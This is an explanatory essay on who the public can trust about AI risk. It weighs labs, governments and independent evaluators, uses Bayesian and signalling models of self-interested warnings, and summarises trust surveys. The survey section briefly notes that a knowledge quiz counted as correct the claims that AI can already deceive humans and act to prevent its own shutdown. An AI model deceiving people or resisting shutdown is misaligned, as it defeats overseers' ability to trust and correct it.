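# Public communication about AI risk: governments, AI developers and independent experts

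## Who speaks to the public about AI risk, and what trust and independence mean

Public communication about AI risk is what companies, governments, scientists, campaigners and journalists tell citizens about the harm AI could do and how to prevent it. The harms range from a chatbot that leaks a user's medical details to AI systems that people can no longer control. Few citizens can check these claims. They cannot watch a model being trained or read its test results, so they have to decide which speakers to rely on. A speaker here is the person or body that an audience takes to be the source of a message.

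Choosing whom to trust about AI risk is awkward because the best-informed speakers are the companies that sell the technology. Governments regulate those companies but also want the economic growth that AI may bring. Researchers and campaigners say they are independent of both, some with better grounds than others. Governments have also begun to teach the public about AI. Their programmes might strengthen people's own ability to organise and ask questions, but they might instead replace it.

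### The speakers and their messages

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned a committee of MPs that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the guardrails he wants other countries to accept, including openness by developers about risks and checks by independent experts. Governments disagree about guardrails. In September Donald Trump posted that the only one AI needs is a strong and smart president.

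Burnham was relaying the view of the AI Security Institute, a state expert body that tests advanced models for the British government. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the institute warned that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, and added that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace. Another state body, the National Cyber Security Centre, said more bluntly that month that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

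The labs, the companies that develop advanced AI models, were also speaking publicly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay that month supporting outside audits and measures to manage the pace of development. On the day of Burnham's appearance, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety.

Most people would have learned about this from journalists. The Associated Press report that WSOC-TV ran as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* covered Burnham, Trump and Amodei together and noted that the British institute's American counterpart has about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Burnham's statement that the institute "is not certain" appears in the text of the report but not in the headline.

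Academics, evaluators and campaigners usually reach smaller audiences. In *Artificial Intelligence and public life* (Simpson, 2026), Athina Karatzogianni, a professor at the University of Leicester, says society needs guardrails against biological threats, cyberattacks, scams and the use of AI in war. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, says in *Why donate?* that its randomised trial found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft European rules that would let officials inspect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because some dangers do not show up when testers can only send a model questions.

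### The case for listening to each

Labs know their systems best. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who are critical of the labs, accept in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that only the developer can supply some facts, such as where training data came from. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' own industry body, describes a division of labour that follows from this, in which internal teams assess the risks and outsiders confirm or supplement their work where appropriate. But a lab that holds the facts also chooses which of them to release.

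Governments can reach many people, and they answer to voters. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *New York State warns against sharing personal information with AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the state's consumer protection division advised residents in November 2026 not to give chatbots their social security numbers or medical diagnoses. About half of the public it was addressing already uses chatbots. A government that misleads people can lose office, though elections are infrequent and depend on many things besides AI. Governments also rely on the labs for much of what they know. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to demand access to models among the gaps in British regulation, and Burnham could only ask the companies to be transparent.

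Independent experts have less to gain from what the audience ends up believing, though they rarely have nothing to gain. Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies at present "write their own tests and they grade themselves." The criticism is fair, but her profession would grow if governments required outside evaluation. Campaigners likewise need donors and attention. Economists have worked out formally when an audience can learn from speakers who have a stake in what it believes.

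### Trust, trustworthiness and credibility

Trust is an audience's willingness to rely on a speaker, and trustworthiness is whether the speaker deserves it, a distinction the philosopher Onora O'Neill has drawn for years. In *How to trust intelligently*, O'Neill (2013) holds that people place trust well when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. She calls simply having more trust a stupid aim. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gives the example of investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings.

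Suppose that Lab A's safety statements turn out to be true nine times in ten, Lab B's five times in ten, and 40 per cent of the public believes each lab. If a publicity campaign raises both figures to 60 per cent, people trust the labs more but are no better at telling which is more reliable, and more of them believe B's false statements. If belief in A instead rose to 60 per cent and belief in B fell to 20, average trust would stay at 40 per cent, but the public would be better off.

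Official documents often skip the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links state AI institutes in ten jurisdictions, values outside evaluators for their support of "trusted adoption". The Commons committee argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. When adoption is the goal, the public's justified refusal to trust a bad product counts as a failure. This criticism applies only in part, because both bodies also propose measures that would make AI companies more trustworthy, such as better testing.

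The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out that people who refused to trust anyone, and relied only on what they could verify themselves, would know very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that nobody can simply decide to trust another person without some evidence that the person deserves it.

Credibility is the audience's estimate of a speaker, and it has two parts. The textbook chapter *Credibility* traces them to Aristotle: expertise (does the speaker know?) and good faith (why is the speaker telling me this?). *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, by Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, uses much the same pair, called competence and benevolence. An audience may rate a lab engineer high on expertise but low on good faith, and a local campaigner the other way round. Trustworthiness depends on what the speaker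 actually knows and intends, so a skilled impostor can be highly credible without being trustworthy.

### Four tests of independence

Citizens cannot see into an expert's motives, but they can ask about the expert's circumstances. An expert is independent of a lab or a government to the degree that the lab or government does not control four things:

- **Who pays.** An evaluator whom a lab commissions has a reason to please it. Philanthropy avoids that problem, but the proposal in Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* starts from the complaint that such money is unpredictable and insufficient. Its remedy is a common fund that the labs fill together, which would loosen an evaluator's tie to any one lab and leave the tie to the industry.
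- **Who grants access to the systems.** An expert who sees only what the developer chooses to show is, in a phrase that Kalkar and colleagues quote, "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them." *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside labs, recommends that both sides settle access rights before a review begins, so that the lab cannot narrow them once the evaluator finds something worrying.
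- **Who can block publication.** Some secrecy is legitimate. The UK AI Security Institute reports its Canadian counterpart's case for openness with "selective disclosure", which means holding back details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. The test is whether the party under examination can also hold back a conclusion it dislikes.
- **Who appoints.** Labs have mostly picked their own evaluators. A Californian law of September 2026 lets a state agency designate qualified organisations instead, though it does not oblige any developer to use them. Designation by the state reduces the experts' dependence on labs and creates some dependence on the government.

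Under all four tests, independence means independence from a particular party. A state institute may be independent of the labs and still publish at its prime minister's request, as the British institute did on 30 November with its letter on the growing risks.

A hypothetical university researcher wants to know whether a lab's chatbot will help criminals write convincing scam messages. The university pays her salary and overheads of $80,000, and the lab gives her $20,000 in free computing credits to run its model.

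The university appointed the evaluator, and no contract lets the lab read her paper before she publishes it, so she passes those two tests of independence. The lab pays for only a fifth of her budget, but every experiment depends on that fifth. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs, but provider credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. She fails the test of access because she can question the model only from outside, on the lab's terms, and the lab can end the arrangement.

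If she finds that the chatbot is an excellent assistant for fraudsters, she may not get more credits next year. That possibility can affect which experiments she runs, even if nobody threatens her. Adan and colleagues found this pattern in twelve African evaluation projects, where evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the computing and model access it required never had more than partial independence. A $20,000 grant from a foundation would solve her payment problem but not her access problem, since the lab would still decide who may use its model. Real organisations are in similar positions. METR, for example, accepts no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", which are equivalent to credits.

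A citizen can use the tests to see where pressure could influence an expert's work, but a dependent expert can still be honest, and her results can still be right.

### Civic capacity and AI literacy

Civic capacity is the ability of citizens and their associations to be informed, organise, deliberate, question authorities and act for themselves. Much of it can be counted, including the groups in a town that work on AI, their volunteers and the hours they give, the local people able to teach others, and the responses that residents and associations send to official consultations. Another measure is whether people who lose a benefit or a job through an automated decision can contest it, and how often they succeed.

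That ability needs more than a legal right. Kalkar and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software company for data about its own algorithm, failed to give the state's auditor credible and timely records. A claimant with no staff or legal powers would presumably have fared worse. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* raises the same worry about AI in public services generally, where the public may face private systems whose workings it cannot see.

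A state can report its own activity as if it were the public's. Greece plans to train 3,000 teachers and held an event on critical thinking for about 800 final-year pupils, according to Thestival's *Μητσοτάκης σε σεμινάριο μαθητών για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Those figures measure what the government supplies. Civic capacity grows if the teachers go on to run classes that local people want, or if pupils start a group of their own. In Times Higher Education's *Onora O’Neill*, O'Neill complains about university scores, saying that metrics "sound wonderful but create perverse incentives". Similarly, a ministry with a target for consultation responses could easily collect thousands of identical ones.

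AI literacy is the knowledge and skill to use AI systems, judge their output and question them. Definitions differ in how much they emphasise questioning. The United Arab Emirates' education ministry urges parents to teach children to check what AI tells them, not just how to operate a chatbot. Gulf News' *Is your child using AI?* lists eight risks from the ministry's guide, which all concern false or biased output, careless use or lost privacy, but not who decided to bring AI into the classroom or how a parent might object. Someone who is very good at spotting fabricated videos may still not know how to challenge a council's use of AI.

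### Informing, persuading and involving

A speaker who informs gives people facts, leaves the decision to them, and succeeds if they understand. A speaker who persuades wants a particular belief or action. Involving people means their answers can change what the speaker does. New York's advice on chatbots mostly informs, but it edges towards persuasion because the division "strongly urged" residents to follow it. Burnham's call to draw a line in the sand is open persuasion. The European Commission involved people, at least formally, when it took comments on its draft rules from groups such as the Future of Life Institute. It involved them in substance only if a comment could have changed the text.

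Informing or persuading the public is easy to confuse with involving it when officials consult a substitute for the public. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, has built a tool that tests draft messages on AI personas, which are simulated citizens that react to the wording. *Before It Goes Public*, the agency's paper, gives a good reason for the tool. A 2021 British poster telling people to stay at home showed women doing housework while a man sat on the sofa, and the public took away a message about gender roles. Personas might catch such a mistake. They help the government inform or persuade people, but they do not involve the public, because no citizen has had a say.

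### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys record whom people say they trust, at one moment and in answer to one wording of the question. They cannot show whether that trust is deserved, and people's reports about themselves can be wrong. In METR's trial, for example, programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped their productivity.

Experiments can isolate the effect of who is speaking. In July 2025 Landrum and colleagues showed 1,502 American adults health advice randomly labelled as coming from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants found advice labelled as the human nurse's more credible. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much, and sometimes more. Because the labels were assigned at random, they probably caused the difference in credibility. But the researchers excluded everyone who failed to identify the assigned source, so the result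 describes only people who had noticed who was speaking. Outside an experiment many people do not notice, so the effect is probably smaller.

Readers can use the public record (speeches, company policies, press releases and inquiry reports) to check what a speaker said against what the speaker did. For example, they can compare Amodei's call for a slower pace with Anthropic's six-week delay. The record is good evidence of whether a speaker is trustworthy, but it shows little about how audiences respond and leaves out anything unpublished.

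Researchers evaluate programmes by testing whether participants come to know or do something that similar non-participants do not. Attendance figures cannot show this. An evaluation that follows only participants also cannot detect displacement, the loss of citizens' own activity when the state gets involved, because the volunteers who stopped turning up at the local group were never in the programme. To detect displacement, researchers also have to count the groups.

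## What theory predicts about interested speakers and public programmes

A citizen who cannot check a warning about AI can estimate how likely the speaker would have been to give it if it were false. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, uses this estimate to help calculate how much the warning should change the citizen's belief.

### How far a warning should move a listener

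Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a particular risk from AI is high, and an independent expert then warns her about it. The expert can make mistakes, and would warn 80 per cent of the time if the risk were high and 20 per cent of the time if it were low. In 1,000 such cases, the risk is high in 300, and the expert warns in 240 of them. It is low in the other 700, and the expert warns in 140 of those. So 240 of the 380 warnings are right, and she should now put the chance at about 63 per cent.

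If *a* is the chance that a speaker warns when the risk is high, and *b* the chance that the speaker warns when it is low, the rule is:

new belief = 0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*)

The table applies the rule to other speakers. The percentages are invented.

| Speaker | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent expert | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
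| Lab that gains attention by warning | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Lab that pays a price for warning | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |
| Two experts with separate evidence | 64% (both) | 4% (both) | 87% | 3% (neither warns) |
| Two experts who repeat the same lab data | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |

The lab that gains attention by warning spots a high risk as often as the independent expert does, but it would also warn 60 per cent of the time when there was nothing to worry about. Its warning therefore raises the citizen's estimate of the probability that the risk is high only from 30 to 36 per cent, even though the warning may well be true.

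A lab that is worse off if it warns, perhaps because it loses customers or faces tighter regulation, keeps quiet about half of the high risks and almost never raises a false alarm. Its warning should therefore raise a listener's belief that the risk is high to 81 per cent, higher than after the independent expert's warning. Its silence should reassure her less than the expert's, leaving her belief at 18 per cent rather than 10.

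In practice she won't know which sort of lab she is listening to. If she thinks the two equally likely, a warning should bring her estimate to 46 per cent. It should also raise the chance she gives to the lab being attention-seeking from 50 to 78 per cent, because attention-seeking labs warn more often.

Interests can shift these rates without anybody lying. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) cites a review of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored research on drugs they already had reason to think would work, which would explain some of the gap. A reader who knew only who sponsored a study would still be right to give less weight to a favourable conclusion if the sponsor was a drug company.

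### Costs, vague words and unexpected advice

Economists have a general account of why a message is more believable when sending it requires a sacrifice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, illustrates it with Michael Spence's work on education. Employers cannot see which applicants are productive. If studying is easier for productive people, they will take a degree that others would not think worth the effort, so the degree identifies them even if it teaches them nothing. The signal works only if the sacrifice differs enough between senders. A sacrifice that sincere and insincere labs would be equally willing to make gives the public no evidence of which labs are sincere.

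By this standard, spending on safety research is weak evidence that labs believe their own warnings, although a LessWrong post, *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their companies*, cites it as such. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists commercial reasons for the spending. A good safety reputation attracts staff and customers, some of the work helps with regulation, and some of it improves the product. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful, so a lab that thought catastrophe impossible would fund it too. The LessWrong post's example of Daniel Kokotajlo is stronger evidence, because he was prepared to give up millions of dollars of OpenAI equity so that he could speak freely, which is hard to explain as a bid for publicity.

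Most warnings are only words, so exaggerating carries no direct penalty. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an informed speaker whose listener acts on what he says. In equilibrium the speaker reveals only a range within which the truth lies, and he can be more informative when his preferences are closer to the listener's. Suppose a lab knows the size of a risk, while the public knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The lab would like the public to act as if the risk were 15 points higher than it is. A finely graded scale would fail, because the lab would be tempted to name a higher grade and the public would know it. The lab can credibly send at most two messages, "low" for risks below 20 and "high" for risks anywhere from 20 to 100. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, its words would carry no information.

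A speaker's known bias can help the listener. Building on Randall Calvert's 1985 model of political advice, Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a decision-maker in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. Garrison Lovely (2024) reports in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told the New Yorker that he had never worried about AI and that it was no different from how microwaves work. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, so his reassurance was predictable and should not change anyone's view much. A warning from him should carry more weight because it would go against his company's interests.

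Listeners can also use one speaker's bias to counter another's. In Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (1999), a decision-maker never gains by adding a second expert who leans the same way as the first. Adding one who leans the opposite way always helps, unless both are extremists, in which case the pair is useless. A citizen who has read a lab's statement would therefore do better to read a critic of the lab than another lab.

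### When several experts agree

In the table, two experts with separate evidence raise the citizen's confidence in the warning to 87 per cent, while two who repeat the same lab data leave it at 63. Goldman proved the general point by comparing how likely the second expert is to agree with the first expert's warning if it is true and how likely if it is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the second opinion adds nothing, and nor does any number of further opinions like it. If the second expert would agree 90 per cent of the time when the warning is true and 60 per cent when it is false, the citizen's confidence should rise from 63 to 72 per cent. A university team is in this intermediate position if it checks a lab's report for mistakes and would have reported any it found.

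In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady replies that the principle behind Goldman's proof is not true in general and that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could mislead, for example, because people choose whom to repeat. If a careful scientist has watched several labs for years and repeats only one lab's claims, her choice is some evidence that this lab is reliable, even though she has no data of her own.

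Goldman thinks a speaker's track record may be the layperson's best evidence, because anyone can eventually check some expert claims. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. Some AI claims can be checked in the same way, such as a lab's forecast that its models will pass a certain test by next year. A warning about human extinction cannot be checked in time to be useful, so citizens have to judge the speaker by smaller predictions.

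### The claim that warnings are marketing

Critics say that when labs talk about catastrophe they behave like the attention-seeking lab in the table, or worse. Their argument runs:

1. To say that a product could end civilisation is to say that it is extraordinarily powerful.
2. A reputation for power brings a lab investors, customers and press coverage.
3. Labs warn for that reason, and would do so whether or not the danger were real.
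4. So their warnings are no evidence of danger.

According to an essay in the science magazine Undark, "Doomsaying is great marketing." Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear the ultimate sales pitch. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's training and failures, which told an alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. Labs publish these cards voluntarily, so OpenAI did not have to tell the story.

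Alarm clearly makes AI sound powerful, but it is less clear that it benefits the companies that raise it. Lovely argues that if it did, more of the industry would use it. He found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm to say explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and reportedly invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because he feared what lawmakers would conclude from them. This is decent evidence that alarm has drawbacks for companies, but it comes from firms with established businesses to protect. A start-up that must persuade investors that its only product will change the world could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

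Companies that warn about AI's dangers also risk regulation. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), members of Congress from both parties were calling for guardrails by the next afternoon, and one renewed his push for an AI kill switch. Companies would not normally want their marketing to have that effect. Critics reply that companies want a certain kind of regulation. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, says executives scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies get to write. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2026) claims instead that talk of danger keeps regulators at bay. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. Lovely takes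 this as a sign that the industry does not want regulation, but a company that wanted to write its own rules would also have opposed the bill.

The claim about motive is the weakest of the four steps. Katja Grace, in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, points out that a community of people worried about AI has existed for decades. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, nearly a year before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He said less about extinction as OpenAI came closer to profit, and both critics and defenders cite this as support. Lovely thinks Altman was yielding to investors and lawyers, while a commenter on his article thinks Altman used the fear to raise money and dropped it when it became inconvenient. Altman's words alone are not enough to tell which of them is right.

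Defenders also cite people with no AI company to promote, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited researchers in the field. Their agreement counts for more than another chief executive's. Goldman notes, however, that a whole research community can exaggerate its findings to improve its funding. That caution applies equally to academics and non-profits who study AI catastrophe and to those who study other harms.

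A citizen who accepts the first three steps should still be careful with the conclusion. Under Bayes' rule, a warning from a speaker who warns equally often whatever the truth leaves her estimate at 30 per cent, where it started, rather than lowering it to zero. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that executives' motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. The marketing argument is a good reason to discount a chief executive's general remarks about doom. It is a much weaker reason to discount an employee who gives up money to speak, and no reason to discount evidence that outsiders can check.

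### The claim that warnings distract from present harms

Critics also complain that talk of future catastrophe draws attention from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfakes. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) says that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas the AI industry points to a bigger, more distant harm.

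Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the complaint out formally and reject most of it. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so they are not neutral either. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects, and if it has those effects it distracts from present harms. They dispute each effect:

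- It increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. They reply that executives in tobacco and energy also dominated policy debates, and did so by playing risks down.
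- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future. They find little evidence that companies do this consistently, and they call it a risky strategy, since a frightened public and frightened legislators would probably regulate the industry sooner.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future systems. California's governor did the opposite, signing bills on deepfakes and vetoing the one on catastrophic risk.

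They also question whether the effects would amount to distraction, since attention to one danger need not take attention from another, and rules on current systems may also reduce future risks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar argument in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, saying it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them.

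The replies are better on cause than on politics. Swoboda and colleagues admit that there could be some distraction, for instance when a method of cleaning biased training data competes for effort with work on extreme risks. Kayser-Bril's best example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the labs' warning about extinction, praised voluntary rules seconds later, and within months, he says, was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This suggests that an alarming speech can accompany weak regulation, but it doesn't show that the speech caused the weakness, because industry lobbying and fear of falling behind America would have pushed the same way. Researchers have also tested experimentally whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms.

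### A state that promotes AI and warns about it

A government that wants AI to spread has a reason to play down its dangers. By Calvert's reasoning, this makes its warnings more informative and its reassurances less so. If it behaves like the lab that loses by warning, a warning raises the citizen's estimate of the risk to 81 per cent, while silence lowers it only to 18. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and vocal advocate of beating China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" after Coxon resigned. The citizen would have learned less from the same words if they had come from a senator who had already proposed a moratorium on data centres.

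However, governments also have interests that favour alarm. A warning can justify a bigger budget for a security agency, new powers, or a prominent part in international talks. A government can also warn of a danger without committing to anything. Von der Leyen's speech obliged nobody to act, so a government that doubted the danger could have given it just as easily. A warning is stronger evidence that a government believes in the danger when it comes with a rule that the government's own industry dislikes.

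People can also mistake a repeated warning for independent confirmation. Burnham's warning to MPs came from the AI Security Institute, so a citizen who had already read the institute's letter should not count the warning as a second expert opinion. Burnham's decision to repeat it still added a little evidence if a prime minister who wants growth would have refused to repeat a weak case.

Krishna and Morgan's result suggests that the public learns more by hearing from both a growth ministry and a safety institute, which lean in opposite directions, than from one minister who has already combined their views. This works only if the institute can publish without the ministry's approval.

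### How state provision displaces citizens' own activity

A government can also respond to AI risk by teaching people about it, but economists who study charity have a theory that this may displace private efforts. For example, volunteers might run evening sessions on AI scams at a library. If they care only about how much help their neighbours receive, and the council taxes them to pay for the same sessions, they will cut their own contribution by whatever the council adds. The council's contribution then replaces theirs and the neighbours receive no extra help, an outcome economists call complete crowding out.

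The result depends on volunteers being pure altruists, and few people are. Andreoni (1989) built a formal model in which people also get a "warm glow" from giving, and Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, worked out the consequences. Volunteers who feel this glow don't see someone else's hour as a perfect substitute for their own, so they cut back by less than the state adds. Most field studies of giving find that displacement is incomplete. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* adds image and pride to the motives, and observes that charities would have little use for fundraisers if donors were pure altruists.

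Organisers can cause displacement even if volunteers do not. Andreoni and Payne argue in *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* that a charity will reduce its own fundraising once it has a grant. The secretary of the library group might stop recruiting on Saturdays and write reports for the council instead. When the grant ends, the group has lost both the money and the habit of recruiting.

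A group that depends on a grant may also criticise less often, even if nobody at the council threatens it. Suppose the group reviews the council's use of AI in housing decisions. Before the grant, it would object 80 per cent of the time if the system were faulty and 20 per cent if it were sound. After the grant, both figures halve. An objection is as convincing as before because the ratio is unchanged, and it raises a resident's estimate of the chance of a fault from 30 per cent to 63. But residents now hear about a faulty system only 40 per cent of the time. If the group says nothing, the same resident should lower the estimate to 22 per cent, compared with 10 before the grant.

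### How it can strengthen that activity

Money can also strengthen a group. A grant that pays for a room and a part-time coordinator may let 20 people volunteer who had nowhere to go. Government grants can also attract private donations. Heutel's *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* models donors who cannot judge a charity's quality and may take a government grant as a sign that the charity is good. This is Spence's idea again, and it has the same limit, because donors learn nothing about quality from grants if a ministry funds every applicant. Heutel also notes that governments may adjust their funding in response to private giving. A ministry might skip a town because its volunteers are doing well. Anyone who compared that town with a funded one would then wrongly conclude that grants had weakened civic life.

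Co-production means citizens and officials producing a service together. Elinor Ostrom's *Crossing the Great Divide* (1996), the classic statement of the idea, argues that the gain is largest when each side contributes something the other cannot easily supply. Officials can provide training materials and legal authority, while a housing association knows which of its tenants the council's software has wrongly refused. If both can offer only an hour of basic instruction, their contributions are interchangeable, and one is more likely to displace the other.

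Theda Skocpol argued in *Diminished Democracy* (2003) that many of America's large membership associations grew alongside the federal government. She worried more about the later shift from associations whose members met and ran them to advocacy groups with professional staff. A programme could repeat that shift by funding experts in the capital but not local branches.

### Counting the net gain

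These mechanisms meet in one formula. If the state adds *S* hours of activity a week and *d* is the displacement rate, the hours of citizens' own activity lost for each hour the state adds, then:

net gain = *S*(1 − *d*)

In a hypothetical town, residents spend 200 hours a week teaching one another about AI and questioning how local bodies use it. The state adds 100 hours. If *d* is 0.6, residents withdraw 60 hours and the total rises to 240, a net gain of 40. A ministry that counted only its own sessions would report a gain of 100 hours. If *d* is −0.2, because the programme brings in new volunteers, residents add 20 hours of their own and the net gain is 120.

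If the state ends the programme in the case where *d* is 0.6, and only half of the lost volunteer hours come back, the town has 170 hours a week, 30 fewer than before the programme began. If the programme ran for three years at a net gain of 40 hours a week, four years at this lower level would cancel that gain. Displacement therefore matters most for short programmes, and pilot schemes are often short. Better recruitment at the end, or a coordinator whose salary continues for another year, might help the town more than a larger *S* at the start.

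The formula counts all hours equally, although they can serve different purposes. If residents had previously spent 20 of the 60 hours they withdrew challenging the council's automated decisions, and the state spent all 100 of its hours showing people how to use a chatbot, the town would gain 40 hours of activity a week but lose 20 hours of scrutiny.

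## Surveys: whom people trust on AI risk

National polls taken about six months apart found that Americans trust the federal government slightly more than AI companies to make decisions about AI, but trust AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly. Both findings are probably accurate, because the questions differ. Polls about who should govern AI give only indirect help to someone deciding whose guidance to rely on when judging a warning about AI.

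### Guidance on AI safety

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey on whom Americans trust for guidance on AI safety. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, covers online interviews with 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. AI researchers at universities were the most trusted source. International bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists also ranked highly. One in five respondents said they trusted nobody.

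That share was higher among people who had never used AI (35 per cent), Republican women (31 per cent) and rural residents (29 per cent). It was also higher among people very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 30 per cent of whom named no speaker they trusted.

The pollsters also tested respondents on what current AI systems can do. The 15 per cent who got fewer than eight of 16 answers right relied more on the industry. They trusted AI companies' executives and engineers as much as university and non-profit researchers for safety guidance, and put technology companies first when asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The 24 per cent who got at least 12 answers right put international scientific organisations first. The low-scoring group has only about 300 people and a margin of error of nearly six points, so its equal trust in researchers and executives is approximate.

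The test itself may partly explain why people who scored higher on knowledge of AI were warier of companies. To score full marks, a respondent had to say that AI can already deceive humans and can already act to prevent its own shutdown, which are dangers that campaigners like the institute stress. Someone who had followed their warnings would score higher for that reason alone. Other measures of familiarity show the opposite pattern. While 39 per cent of low scorers supported unrestricted development, 46 per cent of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert did so, as did 52 per cent of those who work on AI.

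People mostly learn about AI from sources other than the ones they trust most. In the same survey, the leading sources of information were social media, traditional news and science communicators. High scorers relied on science communicators and traditional news, while everyone else relied on social media and traditional news. University researchers have the public's trust, but they will usually have to reach people through journalists or social media.

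The public's good opinion of university researchers may not extend to AI scientists as a group. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a June 2025 study by Dror Walter and colleagues, who surveyed a random national sample of American adults. Respondents rated scientists on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct themselves and benefit to society. They saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they considered them less prudent and thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. Ratings did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025 as AI became more familiar, so novelty probably doesn't explain the negative views. "AI scientist" covers people who build AI systems as well as those who test them, and the word "university" in the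 other survey may have led respondents to think of the testers.

### Decisions and regulation

Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The polling company YouGov ran the survey on its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Independent experts had the highest share, at 43 per cent. The federal government and international bodies each had 20 per cent, state and local government 19 per cent, and AI companies 15 per cent.

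Independent experts have a large lead, but the label probably helped. The federal government is an actual institution with a record, whereas respondents can each imagine an independent expert they would approve of. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, only 29 per cent put independent watchdogs with real power among their top three choices, compared with 47 per cent for legal liability for AI companies and 44 per cent for putting safety ahead of growth.

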